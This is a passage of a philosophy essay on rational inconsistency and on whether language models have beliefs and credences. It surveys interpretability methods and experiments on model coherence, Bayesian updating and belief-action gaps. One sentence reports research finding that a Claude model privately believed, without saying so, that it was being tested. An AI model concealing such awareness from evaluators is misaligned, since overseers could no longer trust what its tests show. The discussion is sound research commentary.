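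Pinto gives an example with more beliefs. Jones believes his friend is a certified engineer, and that only a certain society can certify engineers. He also believes that the society's bylaws set the requirements for certification, that they demand a degree from an accredited school without exception, and that his friend's only degree is from an unaccredited one. Jones has strong evidence for all five beliefs, but they can't all be true. Pinto thinks Jones should keep them all, because giving them up would probably mean losing four true beliefs to get rid of one false one.

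That may be unacceptable to someone who badly wants to avoid error. On Easwaran's scoring, with 1 point for a true belief and a penalty of 9 for a false one, keeping all five beliefs would give Jones 4 − 9 = −5, so he would do better to suspend judgement about them. Anita's answers score 90 under the same rule.

Johnston claims in the abstract that it is "in general" better to draw on an inconsistent set of beliefs than to make it consistent, but in the introduction he claims only that it is "sometimes" better. The weaker claim is more plausible, and Anita's quiz supports it better than Joseph's bet does.

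### Betting on inconsistent beliefs

A person with incoherent credences can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, which philosophers call a *Dutch book*. Suppose someone's credence in a proposition is the price she would pay for a bet that returns 1 unit if it is true and nothing if it is false. If she has a credence of 0.6 in p and 0.6 in not-p, she will pay 1.20 for the two bets. Exactly one of them will win, so she will get 1 back and lose 0.20.

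She could avoid the loss by refusing to bet, but her credences would still be flawed. The two bets together pay 1 unit whatever happens, yet she values them at 1.20. Since the test requires only a set of prices, researchers can also use it on language models.

It is tempting to think that Anita must be open to the same kind of loss. Suppose she buys a bet on each of her 100 answers. Exactly 99 of them will win, so the result depends on how much she pays:

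| Price of each bet | Total paid | Total returned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| 0.995 | 99.5 | 99 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 99 | −1 |

If she pays 0.99 for each bet, she breaks even, although her beliefs are inconsistent. She can also pay 1 for a bet that returns 1 if the quizmaster is right. So people with inconsistent beliefs need not have incoherent credences.

The quizmaster's report limits what her credences can be. Before she heard it, she might reasonably have had a credence of 0.995 in each answer. If she kept those credences after becoming certain that exactly one answer was wrong, they would be incoherent, and buying all 100 bets at those prices would cost her 0.5 for certain.

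If she pays 1 for each bet, she is treating every answer as certain, and she is sure to lose 1. The argument for explosion also treats her beliefs as certain, since it uses all of them as premises without allowing for doubt about any of them. The danger therefore comes from treating every belief as certain at once.

People can believe something and still refuse to bet on it at some prices below 1. Most people believe that they locked the front door this morning, but few would stake their house on it to win a penny. In everyday decisions, people take a few beliefs for granted without working out the odds, and this is usually harmless. Anita can plan a trip to the capital of California without worrying about the quiz. But if a prize depended on 50 of her answers all being right, she would have only an even chance of winning it, even though she believes each one.

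## What it would take for a language model to have a belief or a credence

We can list 100 of Anita's beliefs because she wrote them on an answer sheet. We have no such list for a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. To tell whether a model's beliefs are inconsistent, or its credences incoherent, we first need to know whether it has any and how to find out what they are.

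### How a network holds information

A language model takes in some text and calculates a probability for every *token* (a word or part of a word) that might come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example "New Orleans is in". A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a very low one. To produce a longer answer, a computer picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

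The model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple units, or *neurons*. It first turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer then combines the numbers from the layer before, using multipliers known as *weights*, which are the same for every text. The last layer's results determine the probabilities. The numbers that the neurons produce are their *activations*, which differ from one text to the next.

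The weights come from training. In *pre-training*, engineers give the network the beginning of a passage, often from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the network assigns a higher probability to the token that came next. The algorithm repeats this an enormous number of times. In a second stage, *fine-tuning*, people typically rate the model's answers, and the algorithm makes highly rated answers more likely. Nobody ever enters the sentence "New Orleans is in Louisiana" into a store of facts, and the hundreds of billions of weights in a large model are numbers.

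You believe that Paris is the capital of France even when you are asleep, and occasionally you actively think it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares this with a network, where anything like the lasting belief would be in the weights and anything like the active thought would be in the activations.

### Sixteen propositions in one set of weights

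William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon raised the problem of finding beliefs in networks in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They trained a very small network to judge whether 16 propositions, such as that dogs have fur, were true. Its 16 input units received an encoded proposition, four units in the middle processed it, and one output unit gave a number near 1 for "true" or near 0 for "false".

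Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a network to classify 16 propositions as true or false. It learned to classify all of them correctly, but no separate part of it stored the proposition that dogs have fur, since every classification used the same few weights. They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus one more, and its weights differed from the first network's throughout. Both networks classified "dogs have fur" as true, but they had no obvious feature in common that could count as the belief that dogs have fur.

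Ramsey, Stich and Garon were mainly interested in people. We normally assume that beliefs are separate, so that a person can lose one and keep the rest, and one belief can explain an action while another plays no part. Suppose Alice believes that she can read her email at the office and also that her assistant is there. Either belief would give her a reason to go, but perhaps she went only because of the first. In the small network, it seems to make no sense to ask which proposition led to an output, because they are all stored in the same weights. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs as we ordinarily understand them.

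Few people will accept that conclusion, even if they accept its premise. It follows only if a belief needs its own place in storage, and Chalmers thinks a system can have beliefs without being built around them. "Dogs have fur" and "fish have fur" may share weights, but they still produce different activations, and those may be separate enough.

Experiments on larger networks support a position in between. Chalmers describes one in which researchers found a middle layer that was especially important when a language model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They adjusted that layer until the model produced "Rome" instead. The edit affected more than that phrase, because the model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as someone who believed it was there would do. But the researchers had changed less than a belief, since the model didn't answer "the Eiffel Tower"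 when given "Rome has a tower called".

### Neurons, concepts and propositions

Researchers have long found single neurons hard to interpret, because the same neuron often responds to apparently unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that most neurons are understandable. For example, one neuron in an early image model responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects V shapes, which both have.

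He also estimated that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neurons have one main function and about 7% have two related ones, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* reproduces these figures. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata counts neurons as having a single meaning too easily. The estimates are preliminary and depend on what counts as one function.

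*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap 2026) reports work done at the AI company Anthropic on what each neuron adds to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. To make a model get a fact wrong, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons mostly stood for concepts related to the fact. So Ramsey, Stich and Garon seem to have been right that networks spread each fact across many neurons, but in large models what each neuron stands for is easier to recognize than their small network suggested.

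These pieces are concepts, though, not propositions. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" both when the subject is the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron helps the model with both facts but stores neither. The name "John" can't be true or false, so it can't be inconsistent with anything.

Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition. A system might represent that a war has started because it takes this to be true, because it has the war as a goal, or because it is only working out what would happen. Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's attitudes and the propositions they are about. He notes that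 a complete record may be impossible, since anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. A log could instead list only active judgements, which would be a little like listing only what Harman called explicit beliefs.

Researchers have had some success detecting whole propositions in a network's activations, often with a *probe*, a separate program trained to predict something from those activations. In one experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello, and a probe could tell from its activations whether there was a black piece on a particular square. When the researchers changed the activations to the pattern for a white piece, the network chose moves that suited a white piece. These patterns look a good deal like beliefs about the board, because they can be true or false and they guide what the network does.

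A newer method describes a model's activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write the descriptions and another to reconstruct the activations from them. They report cases in which Anthropic's model Claude "believed, but did not say," that someone was testing it. The training rewards good reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee a true description, so they also checked these cases by other methods. This is closer to thought logging than any method available for Chalmers to discuss, but a description that uses the word "believes" doesn't settle whether the model has beliefs.

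### Four ways to read off a credence

Suppose a researcher wants to know how confident a model is that Canberra is the capital of Australia. There are four common ways to find out, and with an invented model they might give these results:

| Method | What the researcher does | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer token | Compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" | 0.80 |
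| Stated percentage | Asks the model how confident it is | 0.95 |
| Repeated samples | Asks "What is the capital of Australia?" 100 times and counts the answer "Canberra" | 0.70 |
| Probe | Applies a probe for truth to the model's activations | 0.97 |

If the threshold for belief is 0.9, two of the methods imply that the model believes Canberra is the capital, and the other two imply that it doesn't. We therefore need a reason to trust one method more than the others.

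To calculate the first figure, suppose the next word has a 0.72 probability of being "yes" or a similar word, such as "sure", and a 0.18 probability of being "no" or a similar word. The remaining 0.10 covers everything else, such as the start of "As an AI model, I can't answer that." *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Hase and colleagues, 2024) proposes ignoring replies that neither agree nor disagree, so the credence is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18), or 0.80.

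Keeling and Street (2024) object in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that some of the ignored words are relevant. "Probably" expresses an attitude to the question, but it is hard to combine a 12% probability of the word "probably" with a 70% probability of "yes" in a single number. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out such expressions because they think "I am quite sure that p" combines agreement with a comment on the speaker's own confidence, and that only the agreement should count. This works for "quite sure" but less well for "probably", because "probably p" doesn't express full agreement with p.

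The objection may not matter much when a model rarely uses these words. Keeling and Street raise a more serious objection. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can lead to different probabilities, but a credence is supposed to be about a proposition, and both questions are about the same proposition.

Using the model's stated percentage avoids these calculations, but the model produces that percentage by picking tokens at random according to their probabilities, so it might have given a different figure. Keeling and Street add that a model might merely imitate how a careful person talks about confidence.

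Repeating the question many times reduces the effect of chance. But the results then depend on a setting called *temperature*, which controls how much more often the likeliest tokens are chosen. Suppose the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 0.70 for "Canberra", 0.28 for "Sydney" and 0.02 for "Melbourne". Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. "Canberra" rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.0784 + 0.0004), or about 0.86, although the model's weights haven't changed. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from all the tokens. Even then, they see no established reason why the frequencies should match the model's confidence.

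A probe doesn't rely on the model's output, so in principle it could detect a belief that the output conceals. But researchers have to train it on statements they already know to be true or false, and it may learn to recognize some other feature that the true ones share, such as being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". The probes' accuracy had been above 80% on common facts, but it fell to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve, when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not".

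None of the four methods is clearly the right one. Agreement between them would be better evidence than any single figure, especially if they still agreed when the wording changed.

### Whether reports of credences are literally true

Researchers often write that a model is "90% confident" of something. Keeling and Street argue that the researchers usually mean this literally. The researchers are interested in the model's confidence about subjects such as films and chemistry, so they can't just be talking about the probability of the next token. Many of them also want to build honest models, not only to get useful numbers out of them, and they distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-informed person.

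If the reports are literal, they are true only if models have credences, which Keeling and Street think is plausible but unproven. The best argument that models have credences is that this would explain what they can do, such as finding their way around a simulated building and then describing it. But a model might do this by using statistical patterns in language, without any degree of confidence about the building. Even a successful probe shows only that a model's activations carry information about what is true. That information might reflect desires that happen to match the facts, or a belief-like state that doesn't come in degrees.

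They conclude that statements about models' credences might generally be false, even if models have credences, because the methods of measuring them might be unreliable. Someone who only wants to know when to trust a model can partly avoid this worry. If statements that a model marks "90%" are true about 90% of the time, the figure is useful whether or not it expresses a credence. But if the model's figures broke the laws of probability, it wouldn't follow that the model was irrational, because the figures might not express its credences.

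Chalmers tries to avoid part of the dispute by using a broader category, *generalized* attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. Generalized attitudes are convenient for predicting what a system will do, but they don't settle which systems can be irrational, since nobody would call a thermostat irrational.

### Which models ought to be consistent

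Hofweber and colleagues call something *irrational* if it fails to meet the standards of rationality, and *arational* if those standards don't apply to it. A person who contradicts herself is irrational, while a toaster is arational. They argue that models with only pre-training are also arational, but that models fine-tuned to be truthful can be irrational.

Their argument starts from the claim that a false belief is defective just because it is false. Imagining something false, such as that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, is not defective for that reason. In pre-training, a model's task is to predict text, so its internal states are defective only if they lead to bad predictions. A false picture of the world would be fine if it led to good predictions. Much of the text is inconsistent because different people wrote it, so there is no reason to demand consistency from a model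 whose task is to match it.

Fine-tuning can change this by rewarding true answers. The model's states then have the function of being true, and inconsistent beliefs can't all be true. Hofweber and colleagues think training on text chosen for its truth, or connecting a model to a camera, might have a similar effect. They accept that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true, but children also learn much of what they know from adults who can be wrong.

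For credences they use an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose the researcher asks our invented model whether Canberra is *not* the capital, and the same method gives a credence of 0.35. With the earlier 0.80, the two credences add up to 1.15, so they are incoherent. We can score them by squaring the distance of each from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, and adding the results, so that a lower score is better:

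| Credences | Score if Canberra is the capital | Score if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.35 | 0.163 | 1.063 |
| 0.725 and 0.275 | 0.151 | 1.051 |

The second pair adds up to 1 and scores better whatever the truth is. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that does better in this way. So if a model's credences are supposed to be accurate, the model has the same reason as a person to make them coherent.

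The weakest part of the argument is the claim about pre-training. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, not for believing truths, but people have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues would answer that when a model tracks the truth only to predict text, its states aren't defective just because they are false. But if that is a good reason to deny that the model has beliefs, the same reasoning seems to apply to people. The line between models that are only pre-trained and those that are also fine-tuned may therefore be less sharp than Hofweber and colleagues suggest. In practice this matters little, because most people use only fine-tuned models.

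### Four tests for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein leave aside what a model's states are *supposed* to do and ask how we could recognize a belief inside it. They propose four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*. The state should mostly match the facts on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. It can be wrong about economics, but not about whether Paris is in France.
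- *Coherence*. It should be more or less consistent, and stay the same when we rephrase a sentence. It should also cover combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". (This is again a wider use of "coherence" than the one about credences.)
- *Uniformity*. The model should mark truth in the same way on different subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on plants.
- *Use*. The model should rely on the state in producing its answers. If researchers change the state for "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false, the model should stop recommending an umbrella.

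The criteria are most useful together. A probe can find accurate information that the model never uses. A representation of "most Westerners believe this" would pass a test of accuracy on many easy questions and be fairly coherent, so accuracy and coherence aren't enough.

Uniformity is the hardest of the four to justify as a condition for belief. If somebody's brain stored geography in one way and arithmetic in another, she would still have beliefs about both. Herrmann and Levinstein say they include it partly for practical reasons, since a probe that works on only one subject is of little help in finding out what a model believes about others. They also mention evidence that models may not meet it, from a study in which the pattern that marked truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. This might show that a model has no single way of representing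 truth, but the model could still have beliefs.

### Whether a model can be too inconsistent to have beliefs

Under the coherence criterion, a system must be consistent to have beliefs at all. A badly inconsistent model would then have no beliefs, so it couldn't be criticized for having irrational ones. This difficulty is older than language models. Herrmann and Levinstein note that for the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, some coherence is a condition of attributing any beliefs to a person.

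Their own reply is that coherence comes in degrees. People aren't perfectly consistent either, but they are consistent enough for talk of their beliefs to be useful. A model could likewise be consistent enough to have beliefs but inconsistent enough to be irrational.

Anita helps to show what "enough" should mean. A person can have a large set of beliefs that can't all be true together, or Anita would have lost all of hers when she believed the quizmaster. She still gives the same answer about Sacramento however the question is phrased, and she denies that the answer is wrong. A model that agrees both that Canberra is the capital and that it isn't, depending on the wording, lacks this much more basic consistency. Frequent conflict of this kind, between a proposition and its negation, is a threat to having beliefs.

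Hofweber and colleagues can reply differently, because their definition of a credence doesn't require coherence. They measure a model's credence in p and its credence in not-p separately, and their method doesn't force the two to add up to 1. On this approach, a model whose credences don't add up to 1 is less rational for it, but it still has credences, even if it is very incoherent.

The drawback is that the method assigns credences to almost anything that answers questions. A program that printed "yes" 80% of the time, whatever the question, would have a credence of 0.8 in every proposition and in its negation. Hofweber and colleagues can exclude this program because they apply the method only to systems they assume have beliefs, and nobody designed this one to be truthful. But if engineers trained a model to be truthful and it ended up behaving the same way, it would be more natural to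 say that the training had failed to produce beliefs than that it had produced irrational ones. Having beliefs therefore seems to require some minimum of coherence, although it is hard to say how much.

Chalmers's treatment of unreliable models suggests that a model can have definite beliefs about some subjects but not others. If a model always gives the same answer, even a wrong one, he thinks this suggests a belief. If its answer changes with the prompt, he compares its state to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls *in-between believing*, in which a person neither definitely believes something nor definitely fails to. On this view, a model that keeps changing its answer about Canberra has no definite belief there to criticize. It can still have irrational beliefs about other subjects if its answers about them are stable and conflict with one another.

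## What tests of language models' consistency have found

Many experiments have found that a language model's answers conflict, but the conflicts can come from quite different faults. Credences of 0.80 that Canberra is the capital of Australia and 0.35 that it is not, as in the earlier example, are incoherent. If a model states in one reply that Canberra is the capital and in another that Sydney is, it has made inconsistent assertions. If its figure for Canberra falls from 0.80 to 0.60 when a researcher rewords the question, the measurement is unstable and may not show the model's credence at all.

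Many philosophers think Anita can rationally keep her inconsistent beliefs. Hardly anyone defends incoherent credences in the same way, and most of the experiments are about credences.

### Betting against a model's forecasts

One way to test a model's credences is to look for a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to make money against them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models this way on stock returns. They gave each model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return, which could be a large fall, a small fall, a small rise or a large rise. These four ranges can be combined into 14 events, such as "a small fall or a small rise", and the researchers asked about each event in a separate conversation. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date.

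In one case, the model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in the stock's price, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to "either of these". The first two add up to 0.7833, so someone could buy a bet on each, sell a bet on "either", and keep the difference of 0.0334. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does. With a third of a unit on each bet, the profit is about 0.011.

Andrews and Sarkar measure a model's incoherence by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against it per unit staked. The average was lowest for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at 0.002, and highest for Mistral Small 3.2, at 0.199. A score of 0.002 is like giving a probability of 0.502 to both an event and its negation, while 0.199 is about like giving 0.7 to each. The other 13 models, including the then-recent Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in between. The models differed much less in accuracy,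 with average squared errors from 0.197 to 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

Incoherence increased when the questions had more logical connections. Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks separately and then about combinations, such as a large rise in one and a small fall in the other. Adding the combinations raised the guaranteed profit by about 0.0024, more than the model's average for a single stock. This comparison isn't quite fair, because every extra question gives the bettor another bet, so they also compared sets of eight questions each. In some sets, a group of questions (four for two stocks, two for two days) split a single event into all its possible cases, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. These sets produced more incoherence than the others, by about 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

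Irrelevant details made a larger difference. The researchers added a short note from the user to every question, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70%. Most of the seven notes they tried increased incoherence, some about tenfold. In one of the worst, the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of around 70%. This may have pulled every answer towards 70%, including answers about opposite events.

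Chance explains little of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. But the incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events in a single question. The model is a bit like the woman with the dental appointment, whose beliefs conflicted because she had never considered them together.

If the model's stated probabilities express its credences, these results show that its credences are incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar leave open whether the stated probabilities do express them. The effect of the coffee suggests that some of the problem comes from unstable measurement.

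### Confidence in rival answers

Multiple-choice questions allow a simpler test, because a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports higher totals for older models, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The totals were between about 198% and 315% when the researchers presented the options as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they presented them as a user's.

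This may be coherent, although it looks plainly incoherent. Suppose a friend who is right three-quarters of the time picks option B on a four-option question you know nothing about. You should be 75% confident of B, and you should have been just as confident of A, C or D if your friend had picked that instead. Those four confidence levels add up to 300%, but you never hold them all on the same evidence. Similarly, a model that sees a different answer in each conversation has slightly different evidence each time. The results do show that the models gave a lot of weight to who had proposed an answer, probably too much.

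In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on two-step questions, such as "Where was the author of *Dracula* born?" Asking where Bram Stoker was born supplies the first step and makes the question easier. They sampled 16 answers to each question and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. On 31% of the questions, the model was less confident when given the first step.

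Matta and colleagues think this reveals incoherence in the model itself, but a sensible person could do the same. Someone who is sure that Mary Shelley wrote *Dracula* and that Shelley was born in London will confidently answer "London" when asked where the novel's author was born. Learning that Stoker wrote it can lower her confidence, because she may have no idea where he was born.

Matta and colleagues also accept that a bad result can come from the model or from how they measured it. They propose to attribute it to the model only if the measure passes other tests, such as giving the same figure when the question is reworded. Their sampling measure fails that test, since rewording changed it by 0.16 on average. The model's stated percentages changed much less, but mainly because they were nearly always close to 100%. The 31% is therefore better evidence of unstable measurement than of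 incoherent credences.

Language models look more consistent when researchers test them with probes, which use a model's activations instead of its answers. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes on 12 models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The probes estimated the probability each model assigned to a statement, both by itself and given another statement. To become coherent, these estimates would typically have to change by only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject. But the researchers trained the probes on correctly labelled statements, so some of the coherence may come from the probes rather than the models.

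### Changing credences in response to evidence

Credences can be coherent at any one time and still change in the wrong way. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to a patient having diabetes, and treats a test result as three times as likely in someone with diabetes as in someone without it. According to Bayes' theorem, the result should change the odds from 3:7 to 9:7, raising the probability to 9/16, or about 0.56.

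Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, ran a test like this on seven models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model some of a patient's measurements and recorded its estimate of the probability that the patient had diabetes. Then they gave it the remaining measurements and compared its new estimate with the one that Bayes' theorem required, given the model's own earlier estimates. The typical gap was about 0.24 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent of the seven, and about 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The extra measurements made every model's predictions less accurate, except GPT-4o's.

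If these figures are credences, the models updated them incoherently. But the models had to answer with a single letter, which left them no room to reason. They also had to estimate how likely a particular set of measurements was in people with and without diabetes, which a doctor would find hard. So some of the gap may come from poor measurement.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper, found a steadier relationship between evidence and credence. It studied older models, from GPT-2 to Qwen 2.5, that had only been pre-trained. In one example, a speaker is about to name a favourite author, who might be William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the researchers add the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." They compared how far this sentence shifted the model's odds between the two names with the shift Bayes'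 theorem requires, given how probable the model made the sentence after each name.

Their *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between the actual shifts and the correct ones, over 6,460 comparisons. It ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen model with about 15 billion parameters, and rose fairly steadily with size. But all the models changed their credences too little, which the correlation does not detect. On a logarithmic scale, their shifts were 0.3 to 0.5 times the correct size. Even in the best model, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by four would typically have only doubled them.

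This may not be a fault. Hofweber and colleagues think the standards of rationality don't apply to models with only pre-training, and the probabilities here are about what an imaginary speaker will write next. Imran and colleagues say it is unclear whether such probabilities match whatever guides a model's actions. If the probabilities do count as credences, the fault is that they change incoherently.

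### Whether decisions match stated probabilities

Another test is whether a model acts on the probabilities it states. Pal and colleagues asked language models about open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market's odds and asked them to bet. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.7 should bet on it if the market gives it 0.5. No model chose the side favored by its own probability in more than 79% of its bets, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in most of theirs.

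Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, and they usually chose the same side when the researchers changed the goal of the bet, so they weren't betting at random. Their bets were consistent with one another but didn't match the probabilities the researchers had measured. This mismatch is different from incoherence among credences or inconsistency among assertions. It suggests that something other than the measured probabilities guided the bets.

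In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in medical diagnosis. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning) on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

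The main test uses the true diagnosis, which the model was not given. If a model's stated probability reflects all the information it has about a patient's condition, then its decisions about patients with the same stated probability should be unrelated to who is really ill. In all 16 combinations of model and condition, the decisions were related to the true diagnosis, though the effect ranged from negligible to fairly large. Knowing the true diagnosis improved predictions of DeepSeek's decisions about fever by about 23%. The models seem to have used information that their stated probabilities left out.

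Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' stated probabilities were stable and coherent. When they mentioned a different scoring rule, GPT-5 with high reasoning changed its probabilities no more than when they repeated the question. Llama 4 Scout changed its probabilities more than twice as much, so measurements of its probabilities were unstable. All the models had some incoherent credences. A patient's overall probability of illness should equal the average of the probabilities for each possible value of an unknown detail, weighted by how likely each value is. The models usually missed this average by more than a simple statistical model trained on the data did. The models whose decisions best fitted their stated probabilities weren't reliably more coherent, so acting on one's credences may be a separate ability from having coherent ones.

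Later models do better at matching their decisions to probabilities. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models, the strongest of which was GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases from each of three subjects: whether to test patients for kidney disease, who is secretly the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and how social science experiments turned out. They asked each model 16 questions about every case, three about probability and 13 about what to do.

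Smolin and Wilder reason that if a model has a credence about a case, a single number should be enough to predict its replies to all 16 questions. They estimated this number from some of the replies and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the very best models, a single stated probability predicted replies over 90% as well as all the other replies combined. Weaker models' replies were much harder to predict.

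They also described the same decision in different ways. A model might be told to act if the probability is above one third, or that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet could win two points or lose one. In all three versions, someone who wants the best average result should act when the probability is above one third. Weaker models acted at different probabilities in different versions, and often needed more confidence before they would bet. These *framing effects* were largely absent in the strongest model.

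Smolin and Wilder don't conclude that the weaker models lack beliefs, because a single number still partly explained those models' replies. How that number turned into a decision depended on the wording, which is better described as unstable measurement than as incoherent credences.

The contrast with Pal and colleagues' bets is encouraging. Better models probably explain part of it, since framing effects were also smaller in more capable models within this one study. But the tasks differed, and only Pal and colleagues showed the models a market's odds. Predictable decisions also don't guarantee coherent credences, since someone who gave every event a probability 0.1 too high could act on those probabilities quite reliably. Andrews and Sarkar found some incoherence in GPT-5.6 Terra too, although its decisions in this study fitted a single credence well.

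Models that carry out a task step by step may be harder to predict from what they report. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes 682 occasions on which a model changed which action it preferred. Any of its six reports about the current situation changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, on only 14 of those occasions. A model can change its plan without being mistaken about the facts. But in 161 cases the model switched from the best action to a worse one, and in 66 of these all six reports stayed correct, so they didn't explain what went wrong.

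### How beliefs change as a model reasons

Smolin and Wilder also had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case five times before answering, and sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in these probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them.

This is not obviously a fault, since reasoning is supposed to change people's minds, but it makes it harder to tell whose credences the researchers are measuring. If one copy of a model reasons its way to 0.3 and another to 0.6, they may be more like two people who disagree than one person with incoherent credences. Andrews and Sarkar's 14 forecasts also came from 14 separate conversations, but GPT-OSS-120B nearly always gave the same answers when asked again, so disagreement between copies can't explain much of the incoherence they found.

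*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's belief stayed the same as a conversation continued. It used multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so a model can't do better just by knowing more. Size alone did not make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics did. The same training also led to more logical failures, so a model can keep to its choice and still reason badly. Of the experiments so far, this comes closest to testing for inconsistent assertions, because a model that fails it no longer stands by what it chose earlier.

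Dies and colleagues adapted Leitgeb's stability theory, on which a belief should stay probable whatever else the believer learns that is compatible with it. Credences alone don't capture this, since a model might be confident that Oslo is in Norway without having ruled out that it is in Sweden. They define a belief's *graded stability* as the share of the other claims the model doesn't reject that, if learned, would leave the belief's probability above their threshold. The median was 0.88 for beliefs about the locations of cities, but only 0.71 for beliefs about the uses of medicines.

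The researchers then repeatedly challenged the models' beliefs. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs changed more, even when the researchers compared beliefs with the same probability. A model can therefore assign two answers the same probability but revise one more than the other when challenged.

### Telling a model that it has made a mistake

None of these experiments reproduces Anita's quiz. Most test for conflicts between a proposition and its negation, or between an event and its parts, and Anita's beliefs contain neither kind of conflict.

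Some experiments do tell a model that it is wrong, but about one particular answer. Pal and colleagues asked a question, told the model that its answer was incorrect, and recorded whether it kept the answer. They scored models on a scale from −1 to 1, giving the highest scores to those that kept their more confident answers more often. GPT-4o mini scored 0.88 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. In the paper's clearest case of unstable measurement, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on a set of short factual questions when they measured its confidence from the probabilities of its answer tokens, but 0.64 when they measured it from repeated samples.

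*Not One Belief* (2026) compares different ways of challenging a model's answers, using older models such as Llama 3 8B. Repeating the question corrected almost none of the models' mistakes. Suggesting a specific answer often changed the models' answers, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. When a user only wrote "I think that's wrong", the answers became unstable but didn't move in any particular direction. This last result is relevant to the quiz because the quizmaster's report doesn't suggest a new answer either.

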